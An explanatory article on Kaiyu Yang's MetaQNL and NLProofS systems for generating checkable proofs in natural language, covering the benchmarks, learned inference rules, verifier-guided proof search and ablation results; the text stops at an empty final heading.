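# NLProofS and MetaQNL: Kaiyu Yang's work on checkable reasoning in natural language

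## Proofs in natural language: the task and the methods that came first

MetaQNL and NLProofS are computer systems that answer questions posed in English and back each answer with a proof, a chain of small inferences from sentences taken as true. Kaiyu Yang developed both with colleagues at Princeton University. MetaQNL learns its own rules of inference from examples. Yang and Deng (2021) introduced it in *Learning Symbolic Rules for Reasoning in Quasi-Natural Language*, which came out as a preprint in November 2021 and in a journal in June 2023. NLProofS uses one neural network to write proof steps and a second to score them. Yang, Deng and Chen (2022) introduced it in *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search*, which came out as a preprint in May 2022 and appeared at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, that December.

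### Hypothesis, supporting facts, proof tree

Both systems work on the same kind of problem. The input is a hypothesis, which is the sentence to prove, together with a set of supporting facts, sentences that the system may take as true. The output is a proof tree. The hypothesis stands at its root, supporting facts are its leaves, and in between stand intermediate conclusions, which can be new sentences found nowhere in the input. (Yang and Deng's work on MetaQNL has other words for the same things: goal for the hypothesis, assumptions for the supporting facts.)

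Yang and colleagues illustrate the task with a school science question about what solar, as a kind of renewable energy, can be used for. The answer is heating homes. Question and answer together make the hypothesis "solar is a kind of renewable energy for heating homes", and three steps prove it:

| Step | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | homes are buildings; energy is used for heating buildings | energy is used for heating homes |
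| 2 | solar is renewable; solar is a kind of energy | solar is a kind of renewable energy |
| 3 | the conclusions of steps 1 and 2 | the hypothesis |

The supporting facts also include a sentence about wind and one about coal. These are distractors, facts that the proof does not need.

Step 3 has a gap if read strictly, because the premises that energy heats homes and that solar is a kind of energy do not imply that solar in particular heats homes. A logician would ask for another premise, but most readers would accept the step. Such proofs only need to meet the looser standard that *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) set for the people who wrote its proofs, under which a conclusion is acceptable if a person would typically infer it from the premises.

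### Why English, and what it costs

Logic offers a stricter standard because a program can decide whether a proof is correct in a formal system, a language with exact syntax and fixed rules of inference. But someone has to translate the sentences into that language first, and doing so by hand is slow. A semantic parser automates the translation by turning each sentence into a logical formula for a theorem prover, though one wrong formula can invalidate the reasoning that follows. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, knew of few systems that could reliably convert a text of several sentences into a formal theory, and a year later Yang and Deng still called semantic parsing "far from reliable". Both groups had their systems reason directly over the original sentences.

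Language models now do much of the translating, though small ones still often fail. In *FOL-Proof* (2026), on a set of puzzles in simple template English, the raw output of the small model Phi-3.5 gave usable formulas for a whole problem only 47% of the time. A conventional reasoning program then answered 87% of those problems correctly.

English has no agreed list of inference rules, so no program can settle mechanically whether a step is valid. NLProofS instead uses a verifier, a neural network trained on examples of valid and invalid steps. The verifier takes the premises and conclusion of one step as input and outputs a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the step's validity. An invalid step that resembles valid ones from training may get a high score, and even a score of 0.99 doesn't guarantee that the step is valid. A proof checker, by contrast, accepts or rejects each step by comparing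 it with fixed rules, and it needs no training.

Before they turned to English, Yang and Deng (2019), in *Learning to Prove Theorems via Interacting with Proof Assistants*, trained a neural network to write proofs for Coq, a proof assistant used in mathematics and to certify software. A Coq user starts from the theorem and enters commands called tactics. Coq executes each tactic, which breaks the current goal into smaller ones, and the proof is complete when no goals remain. Yang and Deng collected about 71,000 human-written proofs from 123 Coq projects and trained their network, ASTactic, to produce the tactics. ASTactic proved 12.2% of the test theorems on its own and 30.0% in combination with existing automatic provers, while Coq's built-in automation proved 4.9%. Coq does not accept a step that its rules forbid, so none of the network's failed attempts could pass for a proof.

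A checked proof is also only as reliable as the checker's rules. For example, a checker with the rule "if X is Y, and X is a kind of Z, then X is a kind of Y Z" would accept step 2 of the solar proof. It would also accept the inference from "the goliath beetle is huge" and "the goliath beetle is a kind of animal" to "the goliath beetle is a kind of huge animal". That conclusion is false because the beetle is huge only for a beetle. This matters for MetaQNL because a program can check its proofs, but only against rules that the system itself has learned from data.

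### RuleTaker and EntailmentBank

Two collections of test problems recur throughout this work. Clark and colleagues built the first, RuleTaker, with a program that generates a random logical theory of up to 16 facts and 9 rules, derives everything that follows from it, and selects some statements that follow and some that do not. Templates then turn the formulas into English sentences. In one example, the fact "Bob is big" and the rules "Big people are rough" and "All rough people are green" imply that Bob is green. A proof can chain up to five rules in this way, and the length of the chain is the proof's depth.

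In the original version of RuleTaker, a hypothesis was either true or false, and anything a reasoner could not prove counted as false. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) added an open-world version in which a hypothesis can also be neither provable nor disprovable. Yang and his co-authors tested both of their systems on this version. Predicting RuleTaker's answers without proofs was nearly solved from the start. A network that Clark and colleagues trained on questions of depth three or less answered 97.6% of depth-five questions correctly. Producing the proofs was the hard part, but even for proofs, *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) now describes five steps as shallow.

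Dalvi and colleagues' EntailmentBank is smaller and much harder. Three trained annotators took 1,840 grade-school science questions with their answers and wrote a proof tree for each, spending about 20 minutes per question. A second annotator then reviewed the steps. The average tree has 3.2 steps; half have only one or two, and the largest has 17. The sentences don't come from templates, and the inferences are of many kinds, such as replacing "reflective object" with "mirror" or applying a stated rule about common ancestors to horses and rhinoceroses.

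The benchmark has three tasks. Task 1 supplies exactly the facts that appear in the expert's tree. Task 2 adds distractors until there are 25 sentences. Task 3 supplies a corpus of about 12,000 sentences, far too many for the networks of the time to take in at once, so a separate retrieval program first picks 25 of them. The retriever that Dalvi and colleagues trained found only 66% of the necessary sentences on average, which meant that many Task 3 proofs could not be completed from the sentences it picked. Every hypothesis in all three tasks is provable, so EntailmentBank, unlike RuleTaker, does not test whether a system correctly fails to prove a false sentence.

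### How the benchmarks score a proof

The strictest measure on EntailmentBank is Overall-AllCorrect. A generated tree scores 1 if its leaves, the structure of its steps and its intermediate conclusions all match the expert's tree, and 0 otherwise. The published figure is the percentage of trees that score 1. Intermediate conclusions need not match word for word; they count as matching if their similarity, according to a learned measure, is above a threshold. On RuleTaker, Yang and colleagues apply the same all-or-nothing comparison but ignore the intermediate conclusions.

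The automatic score can mark a valid proof wrong, because a hypothesis can have several valid proofs. If the expert joined three facts in one step, and a system joins two of them first and then adds the third, the system's reasoning is sound but its score is 0. Dalvi and colleagues rated 50 generated trees from Task 1 by hand and judged 58% to be correct, while the automatic score gave about 36%. The sample is small, but the gap is about four times as wide as the spread among all the systems that Yang and colleagues later compared on Task 1. The scores are better evidence for ranking systems than for how often any of them reasons correctly. The problem is worst for long proofs, which can be arranged in more ways. It affects scores for the leaves alone less, because different valid trees often start from the same facts.

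### All at once or step by step

Yang and his co-authors set out to improve on neural networks that treat a proof as text. One of these, EntailmentWriter, by Dalvi and colleagues, is a version of T5, a pretrained network that maps one text to another, trained further on EntailmentBank. It is a single-shot method that takes the hypothesis and supporting facts as one string and outputs the entire proof as another, with a label for each sentence and an arrow for each inference. The largest version, with 11 billion parameters, reached an Overall-AllCorrect of 35.3% on Task 1, 25.6% on Task 2 and 2.9% on Task 3.

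Dalvi and colleagues then examined 100 individual steps from the imperfect trees and found that 30 were correct. The most common fault, in 47% of the incorrect steps, was a conclusion that used information from elsewhere in the input instead of the step's own premises. In 41%, the conclusion merely repeated a premise.

ProofWriter, a slightly older system by Tafjord and colleagues, has a single-shot version and a stepwise version. The stepwise version uses a network trained to write one new conclusion that follows from the facts by applying a single rule. The program adds this conclusion to the facts and runs the network again, until the network outputs "None". It searches the derived conclusions for the hypothesis or its negation only after this loop ends, then assembles the proof from the recorded steps.

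The stepwise version does better on proofs longer than any in the training data. Tafjord and colleagues trained both versions on problems of depth three or less and tested them at depth five. In the original true-or-false setting, the single-shot version got 27% of the proofs right and the stepwise version got 88%. A step looks much the same whether it comes second or fifth, so a network that has learned single steps can keep applying them. But the stepwise procedure doesn't use the hypothesis until the end, and Tafjord and colleagues themselves call it "inefficient and unguided".

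### Valid steps or relevant steps

On RuleTaker, a system can derive every consequence of a theory, because there are at most 21 even in the deepest of the standard datasets. A Task 2 problem in EntailmentBank has 25 sentences, which make 300 pairs, and there is no limit to what one might conclude from a pair in free English. In the solar example, a network that works from the premises alone could write "homes are buildings that can be heated using energy", which is true but doesn't advance the proof.

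Including the hypothesis in the network's input can fix this by letting the network learn which steps help, but it creates a worse problem, because the network may then use information from the hypothesis that isn't in the premises. In the same example from Yang and colleagues, such a network may conclude from "homes are buildings" and "energy is used for heating buildings" that solar is used for heating homes, though neither premise mentions solar. EntailmentWriter made this kind of error with a hypothesis about a new moon on June 30. From two general facts about lunar phases, it derived that the next new moon comes 28 days after June 2, a date that appears in neither fact. Bostrom, Sprague and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Deduction through Search over Statement Compositions*, attribute the problem to training that encourages the network to reach the hypothesis without doing anything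 to make its steps sound.

To avoid this, two systems from early 2022 separate choosing the premises from drawing the conclusion. In FaiRR, by Sanyal, Singh and Ren (2022), two networks with access to the hypothesis choose a rule and some facts, and a third network writes the conclusion from the chosen sentences alone. SCSearch, by Bostrom and colleagues, likewise uses the hypothesis to decide which sentences to combine next, but the network that combines them does not receive it.

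SCSearch withheld the hypothesis from the network that writes the steps, which made the steps sounder. Human raters judged 82% of them valid, against 65% for a single-shot network of the EntailmentWriter type. But with 25 sentences and at most 20 steps, the full system reached only 53% of the provable hypotheses, and a search that ignored the hypothesis when choosing premises reached 5%. In NLProofS, Yang and colleagues gave the hypothesis back to the network that writes the steps and used the verifier to catch invented ones. MetaQNL had already taken a third approach, in which no network writes the steps and a conclusion enters a proof only if an explicit rule produces it.

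## 2021: MetaQNL, a system that learns its own rules of inference

Yang and Deng thought rules and learning could be combined, although the conventional wisdom in AI by 2021 was that systems with explicit rules perform worse than systems that learn. They hypothesized that rule-based systems had done badly with ordinary language because people had to write the rules by hand, which is hard and tends to produce brittle systems. If a program could learn the rules from examples, the resulting system might handle English and still produce proofs that a program can check. They express the rules and proofs in a language called MetaQNL (QNL stands for "quasi-natural language"), and an algorithm called MetaInduce learns the rules.

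Researchers in inductive logic programming had spent decades building systems that learn rules from examples, with the rules written in formal logic. These systems need someone to fix a vocabulary of objects and predicates first, and they need a semantic parser to handle English input. Many also restrict rules to a few templates. MetaQNL needs no parser or fixed vocabulary and puts very few limits on the form of a rule, so it has far more possible rules to search through.

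### Sentences, rules and proofs

A MetaQNL sentence is a sequence of one or more tokens. A token is a word, a variable such as [X], or a special symbol such as TRUE, so any ordinary English sentence qualifies. MetaQNL has no information about what words mean, so "big" and "large" are different tokens, as are "need" and "needs".

A rule has premises and a single conclusion. In the notation of Yang and Deng, semicolons separate the premises and the sign ⊢ ("therefore") comes before the conclusion:

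> The elephant [X]; If something [X], then it [Y] ⊢ The elephant [Y]

A substitution replaces each variable with one or more words. Putting "is strong" for [X] and "likes cats" for [Y] turns this abstract rule into a concrete one:

> The elephant is strong; If something is strong, then it likes cats ⊢ The elephant likes cats

The full example starts from four supporting facts: the elephant is big, the elephant is tall, big and tall things are strong, and anything strong likes cats. One rule combines the first three into "The elephant is strong", and the concrete rule above then yields the hypothesis, "The elephant likes cats". A proof is correct if it starts from the supporting facts, ends at the hypothesis, and uses only steps that are instances of rules in the system's set. A proof checker tests a step by looking for a substitution that turns one of the rules into that step, word for word.

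The hypothesis can also contain a variable. Given "The elephant [X]", the symbolic prover succeeds if it proves any sentence of that form, and whatever fills [X] is the answer.

Yang and Deng compare MetaQNL to Metamath, a formal language for mathematical proofs. In both, each step consists of choosing a known theorem or rule and a substitution that makes it fit. Neither is committed to any one logic. Metamath users can state the axioms of many different logics, and a set of MetaQNL rules can be sound or nonsensical. But mathematicians choose the axioms in Metamath, while an algorithm fits the rules in MetaQNL to data.

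### What MetaInduce minimises

The training data contain provable examples, in which the hypothesis follows from the supporting facts, and can also contain unprovable ones, in which it doesn't. A system could get all the provable examples right by memorising one rule for each, with the supporting facts as premises and the hypothesis as conclusion. It would then fail on anything new. To discourage this, Yang and Deng add a penalty for every rule. MetaInduce looks for the set of rules M with the lowest loss:

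> L(M) = |M| − λ⁺N⁺ − λ⁻N⁻

Here |M| is the number of rules, N⁺ is the number of provable examples the rules can prove, and N⁻ is the number of unprovable examples they fail to prove. The weights λ⁺ and λ⁻ set how much each correctly handled example counts relative to the penalty for adding a rule.

### How MetaInduce finds the rules

The algorithm goes through the training data several times. For each example, a rule proposer first suggests concrete rules that might be useful. The proposer is a short program that Yang and Deng wrote separately for each task, and most of its suggestions can be wrong.

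The symbolic prover then tries to prove the example with the suggested rules and any that MetaInduce has already learned. It uses one of two standard methods. Forward chaining applies rules to the supporting facts, adds the conclusions to those facts, and repeats until it reaches the hypothesis. Backward chaining starts at the hypothesis and looks for premises that would prove it. The prover records every path to the hypothesis up to a depth limit. It also does this for unprovable examples, where any path it finds counts against the rules used in that path.

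At the end of each pass, MetaInduce turns the concrete rules from these proofs into abstract ones by anti-unification, a procedure that looks for the most specific pattern covering two given expressions. SCAN, a benchmark in which a system translates commands into sequences of actions, provides a simple case. With an arrow for the special symbol "maps to", two concrete rules might be:

> jump → JUMP ⊢ jump twice → JUMP JUMP
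>
> walk → WALK ⊢ walk twice → WALK WALK

Anti-unification keeps the parts that match and puts variables where the rules differ, with the same variable wherever the same difference recurs:

> [A] → [B] ⊢ [A] twice → [B] [B]

Two sentences can have more than one such pattern. "The tall elephant" and "The elephant" are both instances of "The [X]" and of "[X] elephant", and neither pattern is more specific than the other. ("The [X] elephant" doesn't cover the second phrase, because a variable must stand for at least one word.) The algorithm that Yang and Deng adapted from formal logic works from left to right and always keeps a shared first word, so it would find only "The [X]". They don't guarantee that it finds the most specific patterns, but MetaInduce doesn't require them, because this stage only has to supply candidate rules.

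MetaInduce keeps combining old and new rules in this way until no new ones appear. Some of the resulting rules are useless. For example, "Today is sunny ⊢ Tomorrow is [X]" would prove any forecast. A filter therefore removes every rule whose conclusion contains a variable that does not appear in its premises.

The last step is to choose which candidates to keep, and MetaInduce treats this as a MAX-SAT problem. In an ordinary satisfiability problem, a solver looks for a way to set a number of true-or-false variables so that a list of constraints all hold. In MAX-SAT, constraints have weights, and the solver minimises the total weight of those that it breaks. MetaInduce creates one variable for each candidate rule, which is true if the rule stays in the model, and another for each concrete rule in the recorded proofs, which is true if that step is allowed. The constraints are:

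- A concrete rule is allowed exactly when the model contains a rule that covers it. The solver may never break this one.
- For each provable example, at least one recorded path consists entirely of allowed steps (weight λ⁺).
- For each unprovable example, no recorded path does (weight λ⁻).
- Each candidate rule is absent from the model (weight 1).

The total weight of the broken constraints equals the loss plus a constant, so minimising one minimises the other. The result is still approximate, because the solver uses only the paths the prover has already recorded, and a new combination of abstract rules may create others.

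### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that the training data consist of three commands, "jump twice", "walk twice" and "look twice", and that the rules for the single words are already in place at no cost. There are no unprovable examples. MetaInduce can learn nothing, memorise the three commands, or keep the one abstract rule for "twice":

| Model | Rules | Commands proved | Loss at λ⁺ = 1.28 | Loss at λ⁺ = 0.32 |
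|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing learned | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three memorised rules | 3 | 3 | −0.84 | +2.04 |
| One abstract rule | 1 | 3 | −2.84 | +0.04 |

At a weight of 1.28 per example, the abstract rule scores best by a wide margin. At 0.32, it scores slightly worse than learning nothing, even though it is correct and handles every command, because three examples add up to only 0.96, less than the penalty for one rule. With a fourth "twice" command, the rule would score better than learning nothing.

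Yang and Deng saw a similar pattern when they varied λ⁺ on the version of SCAN whose test commands are longer than its training commands. At 0.32, MetaInduce learned 16 rules and got 85.9% of the validation examples right. At 0.64 it learned 17 rules and got 90.3%, and at 1.28 it learned 20 rules and got 100%. Higher values made no difference. The rules missing at the lower settings were probably ones that too few training commands needed.

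A weight above 1 makes it worthwhile to keep a rule even if it helps with only one example. That does no harm on SCAN, whose data has no errors, but on noisier data it could lead the system to memorise mistakes.

### Commands and logic puzzles

MiniSCAN, the smaller of the two command benchmarks, has 14 training examples in an invented language. "Dax" translates to RED, "dax fep" to RED RED RED, and "dax kiki lug" to BLUE RED. MetaInduce learned seven rules, matching the rules behind the benchmark, and they gave the right answer on all ten test items. On SCAN it trained on only the 400 shortest of about 17,000 examples, recovered the 20 underlying rules, and got 100% on four different tests. One of the rules reverses the order of two commands joined by "after":

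> [A] → [B]; [C] → [D] ⊢ [A] after [C] → [D] [B]

Other methods had already reached 100% on both benchmarks, so MetaInduce's advances were its small training set for SCAN and a list of rules that people can read. The proposer combined training sentences into every possible rule with up to two premises, then discarded those in which a premise had nothing to do with the conclusion. For example, it would not generate a rule that derives the meaning of "jump twice" from the meaning of "look". The filter helped MetaInduce by building in the idea that the meaning of a long command depends on its parts, which is much of what SCAN tests, although earlier methods made similar assumptions. The proposer still left many bad candidates for MetaInduce to reject, such as a rule that derives the meaning of "walk after run" from the meaning of "run" alone.

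A system can also generalise from so few examples without explicit rules. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) got human-like results on a few-shot instruction task by training a neural network on many small problems of the same kind.

Yang and Deng put TRUE or FALSE in front of each sentence in RuleTaker, the collection of logic problems in template English, so that the system could disprove a hypothesis as well as prove it. A hypothesis that followed from the facts became a provable example, and its negation became an unprovable one. If neither the hypothesis nor its negation followed, both became unprovable examples. MetaInduce trained on 10,000 examples for about 20 hours on a machine without a graphics processor.

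Trained on problems of depth three or less, the system learned 79 rules containing 2,869 symbols in total. Its answers (the figures here don't cover proofs) were correct for 99.4% of the test questions overall and 98.6% of those at depth five. ProofWriter, a neural network with 11 billion parameters, got 99.6% overall after training on about seven times as many examples. When both systems trained on problems up to depth five, MetaQNL got 99.7% and ProofWriter got 99.6%.

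RuleTaker comes with a correct proof for every provable example, and the proposer copied the steps of those proofs. MetaInduce therefore only had to generalise from those steps, not find a way from the facts to the hypothesis. ProofWriter trained on the same proofs, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But the difference in size is partly due to the benchmark. 79 rules are enough for RuleTaker only because its templates produce so few kinds of sentence, whereas ProofWriter started from a general-purpose network trained on a huge range of text.

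Even there, the learned rules depend heavily on exact wording. One rule applies to conditions that end in "then they need the [E]" and yields the conclusion that something "needs the [E]". Another does the same for "chase" and "chases". An English speaker would see a single pattern, but the system has no knowledge of grammar, so it needs a separate rule for each verb.

### Real words and soft matching

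To test MetaQNL on natural language, Yang and Deng used word analysis in Spanish, Swahili and Turkish. Given an inflected word, the system has to find its dictionary form and grammatical tags. For the English word "studied", the answer would be "study" with the tags for verb and past tense. Each letter was a separate token. The training set for each language had 1,000 words, with only eight in the past tense and eight in the future, and separate tests on those tenses measured how well a system learns from very few examples. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of a system's predictions that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. The neural baseline is an LSTM with attention, a standard network for such tasks at the time.

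| Language and test | Neural baseline | MetaQNL | MetaQNL with soft matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, past and future | 66 | 55 | 66 |
| Spanish, other | 88 | 82 | 84 |
| Swahili, past and future | 75 | 81 | 80 |
| Swahili, other | 90 | 86 | 85 |
| Turkish, past and future | 69 | 53 | 53 |
| Turkish, other | 85 | 71 | 70 |

Without soft matching, MetaQNL beat the baseline in one of six comparisons. Some of its rules were sensible, such as one that treats the Spanish ending "-áramos" as a sign of the past tense. But many of the Spanish rules were so specific that they often didn't apply, though they were usually right when they did. For Turkish, whose word forms are more complex, Yang and Deng suspect the problem was that they allowed only single-step proofs.

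MetaQNL uses soft matching to apply rules that narrowly fail to match. For example, the rule "The [A] likes cats ⊢ Someone likes cats" does not apply to the fact "An elephant likes cats", because "An" is not "The". Zhou et al. (2020) had described the same weakness in systems that label sentences by exact matching, which miss sentences with similar meanings but different words. With soft matching, MetaQNL anti-unifies the fact with the premise, gets the looser premise "[A] likes cats", and applies the rule in that form. It scores the result based on how many words matched exactly, and an exact match always scores highest.

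Soft matching, which MetaQNL used only at test time, closed the gap on the rarer Spanish tenses but didn't help in the other two languages. The rules there were closer to rules of thumb with many exceptions, and loosening them produced too many false matches. Soft matching also weakens the guarantee that comes with a proof, since a loosened rule is not one the system learned.

### What a checked proof guarantees

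With exact matching, a checked proof guarantees that the hypothesis follows from the supporting facts by the learned rules, but a learned rule can be as unsound as the one that made the goliath beetle a huge animal. MetaInduce learned this one from RuleTaker:

> if something [B] then it [C]; [A] [B] ⊢ [A] [C]

The rule works well on sentences about elephants. But when the facts are "if something is big then it is strong" and "Nobody is big", substituting "Nobody" for [A] gives "Nobody is strong". This doesn't follow, because someone small could be strong. The rule remained after training because nothing in the data contradicted it.

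In some domains, the rules themselves can be checked. In experiments on Sudoku and on transformations of data streams, Li et al. (2023), in *Learning Reliable Logical Rules with SATNet*, extracted rules in weighted MAX-SAT form from a trained network and formally verified that they were equivalent to the true ones. They could do this because the true rules of Sudoku, unlike those of English, are known exactly.

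A person can still read the rules and correct a bad one, which is an advantage over a neural network. That advantage shrinks as the number of rules grows, and free-form English would need far more than 79. Yang and Deng describe their experiments as a proof of concept and say that MetaInduce doesn't yet scale to the millions of examples that natural language may require. The bottleneck is anti-unification, which compares rules in pairs, so 10,000 concrete rules already make about 50 million pairs.

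The experiments therefore support only part of the original hypothesis. A program can learn a good set of rules when a small set of rules generated the data, as with SCAN and RuleTaker, but people could also have written those rules by hand. On real words, where hand-written rules tend to fail, the learned rules mostly did worse than an ordinary neural network.

### The journal version and later work

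The 2023 journal version presents soft matching as a separate contribution and adds a second real-world dataset. Its abstract is more cautious than the preprint's. Yang and Deng now describe "initial steps" towards a rule-based system for natural language and call both real-world datasets simple.

The preprint suggested replacing the hand-written proposer with a neural network, and researchers have since used language models to induce rules directly. Yang et al. (2024), a different group led by Zonglin Yang, asked models to infer general rules from particular facts, both written in ordinary English, and built a dataset of 1,200 pairs of rules and facts for the task. They argue that formal languages handle raw text and ambiguity badly and are too sensitive to mislabelled data. Rules in free English avoid those problems, but applying them requires judging what they mean, which a proof checker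 that only compares symbols can't do.

Language models of the time were also not very good at finding rules. Sun, Xu and colleagues noted in *ItD* (2024) that models were still limited at induction, and that searching for and refining a model's guesses could improve this only so far. They proposed training models to teach themselves induction through deduction, which applies rules to cases. More recent work often checks a model's reasoning instead of learning rules from examples. For example, *VeriCoT* (2026), by Nathaniel Weir and colleagues, tests a language model's chain of reasoning for logical consistency.

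## 2022: NLProofS, a proof search guided by a trained verifier

NLProofS combines a stepwise prover, a verifier, and a search algorithm that assembles the highest-scoring proof. The prover receives the hypothesis but the verifier doesn't, so a conclusion that takes content from the hypothesis doesn't get a higher verifier score for being useful to the proof.

### The stepwise prover

The prover is T5-large, a version of T5 with 737 million parameters, which Yang and colleagues trained further on single proof steps. It takes the hypothesis, the supporting facts and the proof so far, and generates one more step.

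The program makes training examples by cutting up the expert proofs. To teach the network a step, it provides a partial proof that contains everything the step depends on and nothing that depends on the step. It includes steps from other branches at random. In the solar proof, for example, the network is trained to derive "energy is used for heating homes" both with and without "solar is a kind of renewable energy" already in place. This produces more varied training data from the same 1,313 trees.

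At test time, the prover generates several candidate steps by beam search, a method that keeps several likely outputs instead of only the most likely one. A filter then discards malformed candidates, such as a step that cites a conclusion the proof doesn't yet contain.

### Training the verifier on damaged steps

The verifier is RoBERTa-large, another pretrained network. The expert proofs supply valid steps for its training but no invalid ones. Instead of paying people to label some, Yang and colleagues made them automatically by damaging valid steps:

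- They removed some of the premises, or replaced one with a distractor found by keyword search.
- On EntailmentBank, they also replaced the conclusion with a copy of one of the premises.
- On RuleTaker, they also negated the conclusion.

Without the premise "energy is used for heating buildings", the first step of the solar proof would infer "energy is used for heating homes" from "homes are buildings" alone. A prover that is given the proof's goal can generate unsupported steps much like this one.

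The labels are not always right. A step may be acceptable without one of its premises if the missing premise is common knowledge. A conclusion that repeats a premise is valid, as Yang and colleagues point out, but useless in a proof. Labelling it invalid trains the verifier to penalise a common fault of earlier systems, but the score then doesn't measure validity alone.

Two examples show how NLProofS differs from EntailmentWriter, the single-shot system. Given the two facts about lunar phases that led EntailmentWriter to invent a date in June, NLProofS concluded that the next new moon will occur 28 days after the last one. Given "planting trees increases the amount of trees in an environment" and "tree roots reduce soil erosion", EntailmentWriter only repeated the first premise, while NLProofS concluded that planting trees decreases soil erosion.

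### How the search works

A prover that always takes its likeliest next step can't recover from a bad one. NLProofS instead keeps a graph of all the conclusions it has reached, each with the best step found for it so far, and improves the graph in rounds:

1. The prover writes one complete proof greedily, and this proof becomes the initial graph.
2. The program picks a partial proof from the graph at random.
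3. The prover generates several possible next steps for it.
4. Each step gets a score, which is the average of the verifier's score and the prover's own estimate of how likely the step is.
5. The program adds new conclusions to the graph. If a conclusion is already there, the new step replaces the old one only if it gives the conclusion a higher score.
6. The search stops after the first round that changes nothing, and the program returns the best proof of the hypothesis.

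Supporting facts have a score of 1. For any other sentence u, which a step s derives from premises v₁ to vₖ, the score is

> score(u) = min(score(s), score(v₁), …, score(vₖ))

A proof therefore scores no higher than its weakest step. The rule also prevents circular proofs. A conclusion never scores higher than its premises, so using it to prove one of them could not raise that premise's score, and the program would reject the step.

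Suppose, for illustration, that the greedy proof of the solar hypothesis skips the step about homes. It has derived "solar is a kind of renewable energy" with a score of 0.8, and jumps from there to the hypothesis. In a later round, the prover derives "energy is used for heating homes", with a score of 0.9, and then offers a different last step:

| Last step | Premises | Prover | Verifier | Average |
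|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | solar is a kind of renewable energy; energy is used for heating buildings | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Rival | solar is a kind of renewable energy; energy is used for heating homes | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.75 |

The prover rates the greedy step higher, but the verifier gives it a low score because neither premise mentions homes. The hypothesis scores 0.5 in the greedy proof and 0.75 in the rival, since both premises of the rival step score above 0.75. The rival step therefore replaces the greedy one. If one of the rival step's premises had scored only 0.6, the hypothesis would have scored 0.6 too.

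The minimum ignores a proof's length. A proof with ten steps scored at 0.9 gets the same score as a proof with one such step, but if each step had an independent 90% chance of being valid, all ten would be valid only 35% of the time. Multiplying the scores would account for length, but it would also favour short proofs, and NLProofS's proofs are already a little too short, averaging 2.9 steps compared with 3.2 in the experts' proofs. Yang and colleagues describe the minimum as just one simple option and leave others to future work.

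### Results on the two benchmarks

The main competitor on EntailmentBank was MetGen, another stepwise system from 2022. It has separate modules for different types of inference and a controller that chooses among the steps they produce. It needed more human work than NLProofS because its developers designed templates to collect extra training data from Wikipedia and labelled 400 EntailmentBank steps by type of reasoning. The table gives the percentage of proofs that match the expert's in every respect.

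| System | Task 1 (no distractors) | Task 2 (distractors) | Task 3 (full corpus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentWriter, T5-large | 33.5 | 20.9 | 2.4 |
| EntailmentWriter, 11 billion parameters | 35.3 | 25.6 | 2.9 |
| MetGen | 36.5 | 27.7 | 8.6 |
| NLProofS | 38.9 | 33.3 | 6.9 |

NLProofS did best by a clear margin on Task 2, where it also picked exactly the right supporting facts for 58.8% of the hypotheses. The larger EntailmentWriter, which has about fifteen times as many parameters as NLProofS's prover, did so for 48.8%. MetGen was ahead on Task 3, where all the scores are very low, partly because the retriever misses many of the necessary facts.

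In the abstract, Yang and colleagues claim state-of-the-art performance on RuleTaker as well, but in their results table the older ProofWriter is slightly ahead. On problems of up to depth three, ProofWriter got 99.8% of the answers and 99.7% of the proofs right, compared with 99.3% and 99.2% for NLProofS. The gap was widest on the longest proofs, where ProofWriter got 99.1% right and NLProofS 95.1%. In the body of the paper, they call the results competitive, which is more accurate.

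### Where the improvement comes from

To find out which parts of NLProofS matter, Yang and colleagues removed them one at a time and repeated the Task 2 test. Each figure is an average of five runs, with a standard deviation of at most about 1.5 points.

| Version | Proofs fully correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Full NLProofS | 33.3 |
| Search without the verifier's score | 31.9 |
| Search without the prover's score | 29.7 |
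| Stepwise prover without search | 31.8 |
| Single-shot prover | 27.1 |

The single-shot version is their own reimplementation of EntailmentWriter, and it beats the published system of the same size by 6.2 points. Writing the proof step by step adds 4.7 points, and the verifier-guided search adds 1.5. Half of NLProofS's 12.4-point lead over that EntailmentWriter therefore comes from differences in implementation and training settings, and only about an eighth comes from the search method named in the paper's title. With five runs per version, the 1.5-point gain could be chance. The search also doubles the time per problem, from 2.2 to 4.4 seconds.

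The same comparison gives a very different result on RuleTaker, where the stepwise prover correctly answered 64.3% of the questions without search and the full system correctly answered 99.3%. Almost all of the improvement came from the verifier, since search without its score reached only 67.0%, while search with its score alone also reached 99.3%.

Unlike EntailmentBank, RuleTaker contains hypotheses that are false or unprovable. To answer a question, NLProofS tries to prove both the hypothesis and its negation, and a simple classifier compares the scores of the two proofs. If the question is whether Bob is green, the system also tries to prove "I don't think Bob is green". A prover trained only on valid proofs of provable hypotheses hasn't been trained to give bad proofs low scores, so it may give high scores to both. The verifier is trained on steps with negated conclusions, so it gives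 the wrong proof a low score. This ability helps little on EntailmentBank, where every hypothesis is provable.

Yang and colleagues also tested NLProofS on the SCSearch paper's set of provable and unprovable hypotheses, which was made from EntailmentBank. With distractors present, NLProofS scored a randomly chosen provable hypothesis above a randomly chosen unprovable one about 91% of the time, compared with 86% for SCSearch and 65% for EntailmentWriter. But the unprovable hypotheses came from unrelated questions and shared few words with the facts. A plain classifier trained for the task was almost always right, so the test is weak evidence of reasoning ability.

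### A better prover or a better verifier?

Yang and colleagues then used the expert proofs to help each network on the Task 2 validation set. Ensuring that the prover's candidates always included the expert's next steps raised the share of fully correct proofs by 29.2 points, from 37.1% to 66.3%. Making the verifier always give the expert's steps a score of 1 raised it by only 0.8 points.

They warn that the second figure may understate the verifier's importance, because a verifier can't choose a good step that the prover never wrote. Helping the verifier added 8.9 points when the prover already had help. The first figure may overstate the benefit of a better prover, because proofs score higher when they match the expert's, and the helped prover was given the expert's own steps. A prover that wrote equally valid steps of its own would gain less.

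Still, the test shows that the prover's candidates are often too similar to be worth searching through. For example, beam search may return the same step twice with its premises in a different order. Yang and colleagues argue that variety now matters more for the prover than precision, because the verifier can reject bad steps.

### How many steps are valid

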